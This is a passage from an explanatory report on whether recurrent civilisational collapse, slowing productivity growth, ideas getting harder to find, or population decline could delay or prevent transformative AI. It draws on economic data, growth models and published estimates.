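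The simulation is more useful for showing which quantities matter. In six of the seven scenarios that always collapsed, the largest effects came from how fast resources were depleted and what fraction of them survivors could recover. In the seventh, random disasters mattered most. In the Ouroboros scenario, raising the recoverable fraction from 15 to 60 percent cut the number of cycles from three to one. We would therefore learn more from estimating how well survivors could rebuild than from running more simulations with invented values.

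### Would survivors rebuild?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), is optimistic about rebuilding. He points out that isolated peoples founded civilisations independently at least seven times, and that survivors would start with domesticated crops and already refined metal. The philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of recovery at 95 percent or more with today's natural resources, but below 90 percent if people had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports Rodriguez's estimate that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population.

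Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate, in a draft from 2019–2020. She considered a severe case in which survivors lose both industry and farming. She expected farming to return quickly wherever the climate allowed, because it had begun independently in several regions soon after the last ice age. Industry was harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. She guessed that a farming society starting from nothing would take around 10,000 years to industrialise, with a range of 500 to 30,000 years. Her pessimistic case averaged 90,000 years.

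She then allowed for what the old civilisation would leave behind. About 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Books can last for centuries in such places, and survivors could take apart old engines and generators to learn how they worked. With this help, she estimated, recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

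From these times Rodriguez calculated a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery. This estimate counts only the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone first. It assumes that survivors would otherwise recover given enough time, so it isn't evidence against lasting stagnation. When she published the draft more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

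Fossil fuels are the main point of dispute. MacAskill (2022) recommended an essay by the science writer Lewis Dartnell, which concluded that industrialising again without them would be difficult. Rodriguez replies that a lot of coal is still easy to reach. The North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850. Charcoal could replace some coal, but making it requires large areas of forest. Rodriguez's reply also becomes weaker as people continue to mine the coal that survivors would need.

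Survivors might find substitutes for other scarce resources, but using them could require more knowledge. For instance, industry needs sulphur to make sulphuric acid, and miners have already taken most of the sulphur from accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, but they would need to understand more chemistry than the first industrialists did.

The optimists and the pessimists disagree less about the first recovery than about later ones. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about rebuilding many times. The *fruit picking* essay accepts that abandoned machines and buildings would help the next civilisation, but argues that much of the world's refined metal would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years. Rodriguez's best-case range for recovery is 100 to 3,700 years,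 so survivors could rebuild soon enough to make good use of the ruins, or so slowly that much of the metal would be gone and fewer books would be readable.

Even the optimists' figures don't support endless recurrence. If each collapse had a 95 percent chance of recovery, the chance of recovering 14 times in a row would be slightly less than 50 percent. A failed recovery would end the cycle and leave humanity at a low level.

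### Why a modern collapse might be worse

Luke Kemp, who built the MOROS dataset of state lifespans, is more pessimistic. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling food, weapons and information. He argues that Goliaths create the inequality and rivalry that later destroy them. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) reports Kemp's view that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse, and that they ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell.

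Kemp doesn't expect the next collapse to be so mild. In *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Carrington quotes him calling self-destruction the most likely outcome. *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), Peace Magazine's review of the book, reports his estimate of a 20 to 50 percent chance of global collapse before 2100 and adds that the damage might be permanent. Today's societies depend on one another more than past ones did and have far more destructive weapons. Blanco and colleagues cite research finding that the climate effects of a nuclear war could expose more than five billion people to famine.

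These are good reasons to think a global collapse would be worse than a regional one, but they don't show that one is likely. As the Peace Magazine reviewer objects, past collapses may be a poor guide to the future, and Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is simply a more intense version of the past. If the modern world differs so much that its collapse could be permanent, we can't learn much about the timing of that collapse from the lifespans of ancient states. Kemp's estimate is best read as an expert's judgement about present dangers, only loosely informed by his historical data.

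Kemp's book describes many cycles in humanity's past, but his worst case for its future is a single collapse with no recovery. That would make him an opponent of the cyclical view of that future.

### How much could collapse delay AI?

Collapse can delay transformative AI only if it comes first, so its importance depends on how many years of development remain. Suppose the risk is 1 in 220 a year, which corresponds to the average lifespan of about 220 years that Arbesman found for ancient empires. The chance of a collapse within *t* years is

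1 − (219/220)ᵗ,

which is about 7 percent over 15 years and 37 percent over a century. The table compares this with two other sources. One is Kemp's range, treated as a constant yearly risk from 2025 to 2100. The other is a count in the Peace Magazine review, according to which 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared. Taken at face value, that is a risk of about 1 in 700 a year.

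| Basis of the estimate | What ends | Within 15 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern states since 1816 | One state | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Ancient empires | One state | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| Kemp, low figure | Global civilisation | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Kemp, high figure | Global civilisation | 13% | 37% | 60% |

If a forecaster ignored collapse and gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 15 years, accounting for the yearly risk of collapse that ancient empires faced would lower that chance to about 47 percent at the lowest. The same yearly risk would require a much larger correction from a forecaster who expected AI only after a century of work.

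However, the figures for single states can't simply be applied to the world, because a state can end without collapsing and other countries can continue the work. But if every country depends on the same few suppliers, losing one of them could stop progress everywhere.

Suppose that four countries matter to AI development, and that each independently has a 7 percent chance of being put out of action within 15 years. If any one of them could develop AI alone, the chance of losing all four is about 1 in 42,000. If each makes a part that nobody else can supply, such as the machines that print advanced chips, there is about a 25 percent chance of losing at least one country and stopping the work. The real risk lies somewhere between these figures, because countries can stockpile chips and build new factories, though slowly. But a broken supply chain is much less severe than the collapse of civilisation,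 and would probably delay AI by years or decades rather than millennia.

The risks are also linked. A war between great powers could disable several suppliers at once. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures could become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models and infrastructure. Such links would make global collapse more likely than a calculation that treats states separately would imply, although correlated failures can still fall far short of collapse.

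### Would AI cause collapse or end the cycle?

ZME Science's *self termination is most likely* lists AI beside climate change and nuclear war among the threats Kemp discusses. In a passage that Kilian quotes, Kemp describes data as a new resource that the powerful can seize, as earlier rulers seized grain. Companies and intelligence agencies use this data to automate thinking and to speed up existing activities such as mass surveillance and the search for fossil fuels. On this view, AI speeds up what a fragile system already does without removing the inequality that made it fragile.

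Peter Turchin's work points to a similar danger. The 2026 brief by Hoyer and colleagues, which he co-wrote, describes a "wealth pump", in which the rich use their position to gain more wealth and power. This feeds the elite overproduction that Turchin blames for past crises. The brief doesn't discuss AI, but AI could drive such a pump. If AI reduced the demand for office workers and its owners kept most of the gains, wages would fall behind output and more graduates would compete for fewer good jobs.

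AI that is not yet transformative could delay more capable systems by helping to cause unrest or war that interrupts work on them. But the brief's theory concerns crises within states. Such a crisis could lead to a global collapse only if the unrest spread to most of the countries that matter or led to a major war.

Bostrom describes how AI might instead end the danger of recurring collapse. He suggests that within a few centuries people may develop superintelligence, an intellect far better than the human brain in practically every field. Creating it would pose grave risks, but a civilisation that survived them could use the superintelligence's foresight and planning to avoid later disasters. Settlements on other planets could reduce the danger further. If this is right, a civilisation would need to develop such AI safely before collapsing only once to end the cycle.

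The *fruit picking* essay raises the fair objection that beneficial AI might only speed up ordinary life, with most of the same risks. A world with excellent AI scientists could still have rival governments with nuclear weapons. AI would end the cycle only if people used it to remove the causes of collapse, for example by finding cheap energy or making agreements between states easier to enforce. AI could be transformative without being used this way, so a collapse might come after transformative AI as well as before it.

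### Delay or never?

Collapse would prevent transformative AI altogether only if it came before AI and no later civilisation ever built it. A 7 percent chance of collapse and a 10 percent chance that nobody recovers give a 0.7 percent chance of this outcome. A 37 percent chance of collapse and the 76 percent chance that no successor settles around other stars under strong resource depletion give 28 percent. The second figure is probably too high even on those assumptions, because settling around other stars should take longer than building transformative AI.

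Recurrent collapse gives a reason to expect some chance of delay, possibly of centuries or millennia, but little reason to expect that AI will never come. More cycles mean more attempts, which make eventual success more likely unless each attempt is much harder than the last. A stronger argument for "never" would be that resource depletion or a ruined climate would hold humanity permanently below the level needed to build AI. Neither recurrent collapse nor permanent stagnation gives a reason to expect small effects from AI if a civilisation does build it.

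## Are productivity growth and innovation slowing down?

A civilisation could also stop advancing without collapsing. Some economists think the richest countries have been moving in this direction since about 1970, either because the inventions that transformed daily life could only be made once or because new ideas now take much more research to find. Most of the evidence is American, since the United States has detailed records and has been at the technological frontier throughout.

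### Gordon and Cowen

Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique because its great inventions could happen only once. Electric light replaced lamps and candles, taps replaced carried water, and engines replaced horses. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and passengers fly no faster today. Gordon considered computers a major advance, but thought they had changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information processing. He forecast that American output per hour would grow by about 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. He expected ordinary people's incomes to grow more slowly than that because of ageing, inequality, public debt and slower gains in education.

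Tyler Cowen had made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit": free land, a stock of powerful new technologies, and clever but uneducated children. In 1900 only about 6 percent of young Americans finished high school. Sending most of them to high school raised output enormously, but a country can do that only once. Cowen was more hopeful about the future, however, and expected growth to recover when new technologies matured.

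Neither of them predicted a plateau. Gordon expected invention to continue at roughly its pace since 1970, and Cowen thought the slowdown was temporary.

### What total factor productivity measures

Output per hour, also called labour productivity, can rise simply because workers have more machines. To isolate better methods and technology, economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital. Its growth is approximately

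*g*(TFP) = *g*(output) − *α* × *g*(capital) − (1 − *α*) × *g*(labour),

where each *g* is a yearly growth rate and *α* is capital's share of total costs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in American private business outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital grew by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent. The labour figure counts changes in workers' age and education as well as their hours. These numbers imply that *α* is about 0.375, so capital and labour together grew by 0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1 = 1.7 percent. The remainder is TFP growth, which the Bureau puts at 0.8 percent after rounding.

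Because TFP is a remainder, it includes much more than invention, including any errors in the other figures. It rises when workers move to better-run firms. It also rises when a factory adds a night shift, because output grows while the number of machines stays the same. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a version that tries to remove changes in how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment.

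### American productivity up to 2026

Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, but only about a third as fast between 1970 and 2014.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in TFP, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

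TFP growth has been much slower since 1990 than it was in the middle of the twentieth century, but it has not kept slowing. It was slightly faster in 2019–2025 than in the 1990s. Single years are a poor guide to the trend, since FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows a rise of 3.9 percent in 2021 and a fall of 1.1 percent in 2022.

Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December. That is nearly twice Gordon's forecast and slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. But this period covers less than seven years of his 25-year forecast, and the newest numbers are provisional. Within weeks, the Bureau raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent.

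The San Francisco figures are less encouraging. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that TFP grew by 2 percent a year in 1996–2004, 0.5 percent in 2005–2022 and 0.7 percent from 2023 to mid-2026. Output per hour has grown by 2.5 percent a year since 2023, but more than half of that growth came from additional capital and more intensive use of workers and equipment. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, TFP adjusted for how intensively workers and equipment are used fell by 0.4 percent in the four quarters to mid-2026. Technology probably did not get worse, because intensity of use has to be estimated rather than observed directly, and any error in the estimate changes the adjusted figure.

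The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey sees the whole record as one long slowdown with a single interruption. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he notes that output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the burst faded. It is hard to tell whether another burst has begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model that sorts history into periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the chance that the United States was in a fast period at 57 percent based on output per hour, but 21 percent based on TFP. When the researchers gave the model only the data up to 1997, its results were similarly mixed, even though the computer boom was already under way.

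### How much of the recent rise comes from AI?

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so economists have to estimate its contribution indirectly. Highfill and Samuels compared industries that used AI heavily with others and found that AI raised productivity, but the result was weaker under a different assumption about when AI use had become widespread.

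*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) gives one of the highest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Based on a national survey of how workers use generative AI, it calculates that the technology might have raised output per hour by up to 1.3 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Output per hour grew 2.16 percent a year over the following two and a half years, compared with 1.43 percent before the pandemic, which left it about 1.8 percent above the earlier trend. AI could therefore explain at most about 70 percent of the gain above trend, and less if workers spent some of the time they saved on something other than extra work.

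Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, gave a much lower figure to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), he suggests that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He estimates that output per hour grew 2.1 percent a year over that period. If it would otherwise have grown 1.5 percent a year, the extra growth totals about four percentage points, and AI accounts for about an eighth of it.

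Other evidence suggests that AI accounts for only a small share of the recent rise in productivity. Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread. In an analysis reported in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that industries using a lot of AI have faster productivity growth, but already did before the pandemic. He attributes the national rise mainly to heavier use of existing factories, computers and hotel rooms.

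*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, found that an industry with ten percentage points more firms using AI tended to have productivity growth about two points higher. But AI use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, had risen more than that of the information industry, which uses more AI.

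Some economists see a larger effect. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), infers a large contribution from AI because the technology industry's output rose while its employment fell. But a firm that had hired too many people could also cut staff without losing output. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, initially saw no effect in the national figures but changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision.

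The history of computers is a reason not to treat these estimates as final. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that computers were missing from the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels recall that it took about 13 years to reach a consensus that computers had contributed a great deal. During those years, the government also had to change how it counted software and computer prices. Today's estimates are decent evidence that AI had not ended the productivity slowdown by mid-2026, but weak evidence about AI's eventual effect.

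### Are ideas getting harder to find?

TFP growth could slow because researchers are trying less hard or because each of them achieves less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated these possibilities with a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher salaries would not be counted as more research effort.

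Computer chips are their clearest example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, growing about 35 percent a year. This rate stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2014, while the number of researchers needed to maintain it grew more than 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before.

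Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in farming and medicine. For crops, they compared yield growth with research on seeds and related fields. For diseases, they compared the years of life saved with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. The ranges below show how much their estimates depend on how they counted research.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time for it to halve |
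|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 years |
| Soybean yields | 4.4–7.3% | 9–16 years |
| Heart disease | 3.7–7.2% | 10–19 years |
| Breast cancer | 6.1–10.1% | 7–11 years |
| New drugs approved | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 14 years |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in the whole economy by total factor productivity (TFP). It finds that since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Because research productivity is growth divided by research effort, growth itself fell by a factor of only about 1.8 (41/23). Most of the fall in research productivity therefore comes from the increase in research effort, which brought no matching increase in growth.

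The whole-economy result is also the easiest to explain without assuming that research has become harder. Suppose an economy makes 100 kinds of product, with ten researchers improving each. If it later makes 2,000 kinds, still with ten researchers each, it employs 20 times as many researchers even though improving any one product is no harder. The case studies of chips, corn and breast cancer avoid this problem because each covers a single target, and research productivity fell in all three.

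Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a different objection, that steady percentage growth may be the wrong standard. If a team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre every year, yields grow by 4 percent when they start at 50 bushels and by 2 percent when they reach 100. Measured by percentage growth, the team's productivity halves, although it achieves as much each year. Chips are a more striking case. Every doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all earlier progress combined, so chip researchers have become vastly more productive in absolute terms.

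Ideas are getting harder to find in the sense that each further percentage point of improvement takes more researchers. This is the relevant sense for stagnation because economic growth is measured as a percentage. Growth could continue at a steady rate as long as research effort kept expanding quickly enough, so any forecast depends heavily on the future supply of researchers, human or artificial.

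### Are new discoveries less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether new work was replacing earlier ideas or merely building on them. Their measure, the CD index, uses later citations. If people who cite a paper ignore the sources it relied on, it has probably made those sources obsolete. If they cite both, it has probably consolidated existing knowledge. The formula is

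CD = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃),

where *n*₁ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, *n*₂ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and *n*₃ the number that cite only its sources. The index runs from −1, for work that only consolidates, to 1, for work that only disrupts.

Counting citations over five years, the three researchers found that the average index fell by 92 to 100 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field, and by 79 to 92 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, and the average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew. This is less alarming than a disappearance of breakthroughs, although it fits the finding that more researchers produce no more growth.

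Missing data may explain much of the fall. A paper with no recorded sources has an *n*₂ and an *n*₃ of zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. For example, if 20 percent of old records lack sources and the other 80 percent average 0.05, the overall average is 0.24. If only 2 percent of recent records lack sources and the rest still average 0.05, the overall average is about 0.07, a fall of about 70 percent without any change in science.

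*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) looked for this problem in the real data by checking 100 randomly chosen patents and papers that had no recorded sources and a score of 1. In the original documents, 98 percent of the patents and 93 percent of the papers did cite sources. After adjusting for such records, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

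*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a regression that estimates the effect of missing sources separately from that of publication year. Papers still became less disruptive over time, and by the late 1960s the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. But a paper from 1969 scored only about 0.013 below the baseline, while having no recorded sources raised a paper's score by 0.69, more than 50 times as much. The reply therefore makes the decline harder to dismiss entirely, but it also confirms that incomplete records strongly affect the index.

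Longer reference lists can also lower a paper's disruption score. Suppose 60 later works cite only a certain paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 120 cite only its sources. Its score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. If the paper had listed more sources, so that 320 later works cited only its sources, the score would be (60 − 20)/400, or 0.1, even though later works cited the paper itself in the same way. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that reference lists have grown so much that scores from different decades are not comparable.

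The CD index is thus poor evidence that science has become less original. Scientists might be making smaller advances, as we would expect from the results of Bloom and his co-authors, but the sharp decline in the index reported in 2023 depends too much on old records and changing citation habits to confirm it.

### Good ideas, less growth

Even if researchers find as many ideas as before, businesses might get less growth from them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by following the patents of all American firms for 45 years. They used patents to count ideas, which let them study the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth.

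The average number of patents per unit of research spending and staff rose. In the 2025 version, released through the Census Bureau, Fort and colleagues also found little evidence of a long-run fall in high-quality patenting, so trivial patents alone do not explain the increase.

The step from patents to growth is more complicated. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

growth in a firm's output per worker = *a* + *b* × growth in its patents.

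The value of *b* stayed fairly steady, so a firm that increased its patenting gained about as much as it would have decades earlier. The value of *a*, a firm's growth without any increase in patents, fell. For example, if *b* is 0.2 and a firm's patents grow by 5 percent a year, they add one percentage point to its growth. If *a* drops from 2 to 1, the firm's total growth drops from 3 percent to 2, although its own inventions are worth as much as before.

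These results and those of Bloom and his co-authors can both be true, because the two teams measured different things. Patents cover inventions of any size, while Moore's law tracks actual improvement in chips, so chip companies could obtain more patents per researcher every year and still need 18 times as many researchers for each doubling. In addition, *b* captures only what a firm gains from its own patents. Firms also learn a great deal from universities and competitors, and a decline in useful ideas from those sources would appear in *a*. The results are good evidence that corporate laboratories have not become unproductive, but they do not prove that ideas in general are as easy to find as before.

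The search for causes of the slowdown in productivity growth should extend beyond research. The magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. A better product adds little to national productivity if customers stay with established firms or its inventor cannot expand.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Mismeasurement probably hides some growth, but not nearly enough to explain the slowdown. Free maps and video calls add little to measured output, but statisticians have always missed some of the value of new goods, including antibiotics and electric light. To explain a slowdown, the missing part must have grown. Chad Syverson (2017) estimated that the American slowdown after 2004 had reduced annual output by about 3 trillion dollars by 2015, far more than most estimates of the unmeasured value of the internet. Productivity growth had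 also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used more digital technology.

The shift towards services should reduce productivity growth, because productivity is easier to raise in manufacturing than in services such as haircuts. If it grows by 3 percent a year in manufacturing and 1 percent in services, it grows by 1.8 percent in an economy that is 40 percent manufacturing and by 1.4 percent in one that is 20 percent manufacturing. But American manufacturing no longer has the faster growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that its output per hour grew by 0.1 percent a year in 2007–2019 and has grown by 0.3 percent a year since, compared with 2.3 percent for business as a whole. The shift towards services cannot explain this stagnation within manufacturing.

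Ageing has a large effect on output per person, because retired people consume but don't produce. In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath attributed roughly 0.8 points of a 1.25-point fall in American growth per person to slower growth in the number, education and experience of workers, and about 0.2 points to the shift to services. He saw both as results of success, since richer people have smaller families and buy more services. But ageing explains much less of a fall in TFP, which already allows for the size and skills of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, improvements in workers' skills and experience have added a steady 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year to labour input since 1990. An older society might still have fewer people starting companies.

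Weaker competition fits the results of Fort and her colleagues well, because dominant firms can profit from their own inventions while making it harder for others to catch up. Jan De Loecker and two co-authors (2020) estimated that American firms charged prices 21 percent above the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 and 61 percent above it in 2016. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, before this rise began, and sped up in the late 1990s while it continued. Large firms may also have gained market share because they used new technology better, in which case concentration would be partly a result of innovation.

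Regulation fits the timing of the slowdown better, since the United States adopted many of its major environmental and safety laws around 1970. It probably matters a great deal in some industries. Planning rules heavily affect construction, for example, where output per worker has fallen since 1970. But Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) found that start-up rates and job turnover had not fallen more in heavily regulated industries than in others. Regulation is therefore a more plausible cause of particular failures, such as expensive housing, than of a slowdown across the whole economy and in many countries at once.

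### How much of the stagnation thesis holds up?

Productivity growth has slowed since the middle of the twentieth century. At Gordon's mid-century rate of 1.9 percent a year, TFP doubles in 37 years, but at the 2019–2025 rate of 1.0 percent it takes 70. It is also well established that steady percentage gains require more and more researchers, at least in the fields Bloom et al. examined. The causes are much less certain, and several probably contribute.

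The evidence for stagnation in the strict sense, a lasting fall in growth towards zero, is weak. American TFP growth has fluctuated since 1990 around a low but positive average. These data give even less support to Gordon's claim that no future invention will match electricity, because productivity figures reflect only inventions already in use. An economist in 1870 could not have predicted electric power from the productivity figures of the previous fifty years.

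## Could growth stop for good?

Each researcher now adds less to growth than before, and rich economies have kept growing largely by employing many more researchers. The number of researchers can't rise forever, and low birth rates may eventually make it fall. Whether growth would then slow or stop depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long the population keeps shrinking.

### How growth depends on research effort

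Economists describe the link between research and technology with an idea production function. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a version that can be written as

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

- *A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity.
- *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
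- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace of research.
- *λ* (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is 3/4, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work, they produce only 68 percent more.
- *β* (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If it is 3, then each time technology doubles, a team of the same size produces only an eighth of its former percentage growth.

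Growth can stay steady only if the right-hand side stays constant, so *L*^*λ* must grow exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. The first grows at *λ* times the growth rate of *L*, and the second at *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Setting them equal gives

long-run growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *L*.

An economy moves towards this rate on its own. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because technology comes from research within the economy but its long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A permanent research subsidy would make people richer than they would otherwise be, but it would speed up growth only temporarily.

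Jones takes *β* to be about 3 when *λ* is 1, based on case studies by Bloom and colleagues. The table uses these values, with the level of technology set to 1 today and growing at first by 1 percent a year.

| Research effort | Long-run growth of technology | Level after 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 1.3% a year | 3.5 | 50 | 560,000 |
| Grows 1% a year | 0.33% a year | 1.8 | 3.9 | 40 |
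| Stays constant | Fades towards zero | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | Fades to zero | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first row is close to what has happened in the United States, where research effort has grown by roughly 4 percent a year since the 1930s. That growth can't continue for long with human researchers, because after 1,000 years it would require about 2 × 10^17 times as many of them. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly American growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. One of these is the rising share of people who work in research, which can't exceed 100 percent.

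With constant research effort, growth falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent after a century and 0.03 percent after a millennium. Technology doubles in about 230 years and takes almost 1,900 more to double again, but it never reaches a ceiling. These results would change if higher output led to more researchers, as it may have when extra food supported more people, or if machines did the research.

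### The empty planet

Jones asked what would happen if the population kept shrinking indefinitely. He assumed that everyone has some chance of finding ideas while working, so the whole population, *N*, replaces *L*. He also assumed that income per person rises in proportion to technology.

Rearranging the equation shows why a shrinking population matters so much. Each year's research adds an amount to *A*^*β* that is proportional to *N*^*λ*. If the population is constant, the same amount is added every year and the total grows without limit. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the additions shrink by a fixed percentage too, and their sum is finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling of

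*A*₀ × (1 + *βg*/(*λη*))^(1/*β*),

where *A*₀ is its starting level, *g* its initial growth rate and *η* (eta) the rate at which the population shrinks. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet result", in which living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

If *g* and *η* are both 1 percent, the ceiling is about 60 percent above today's income when *β* is 3 and *λ* is 1. It is about 90 percent above when *β* is 2 and *λ* is 3/4, which also fits the evidence from Bloom and colleagues. Half of the gain would come within about 50 to 75 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures match a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year.)

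The ceiling would exist even if ideas weren't getting harder to find. If *β* were zero, a constant population would produce steady growth for ever, but a population shrinking by 1 percent a year would still end up only 2.7 times as rich as today. Rejecting the evidence on falling research productivity therefore doesn't answer the argument about population.

More capital per person wouldn't remove the ceiling either. When a population shrinks, fewer people share its factories and roads, but Jones points out that capital wears out by at least 3 to 5 percent a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent or less. People would have to keep replacing what wears out, and the amount of capital per person would level off.

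Jones's model may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that knowledge is never lost. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, while the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. That is reasonable for a world with billions of people and libraries, but less so for a population that has fallen to a few million and is still shrinking.

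In another version of the model, parents choose how many children to have. They don't consider that their children might discover something useful to everybody, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this, but if it waited too long, even the best policy might leave the population shrinking.

### Will the population shrink?

The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) forecasts that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The head of the UN's Population Division put the chance of a peak this century at about 80 percent, compared with 30 percent a decade earlier (AP, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*).

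The peak may come much sooner. In *Terra Incognita*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. They put this number at about 2.2 for the world, slightly above the usual 2.1 for rich countries, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected.

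Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also separated a worldwide component of fertility from the trends of 236 countries. The worldwide component peaked in 1978, and 219 of the national trends are falling, while none has levelled off. They found no standard explanation, such as housing costs or women's education, that fits the whole pattern, so it is hard to say what would reverse it.

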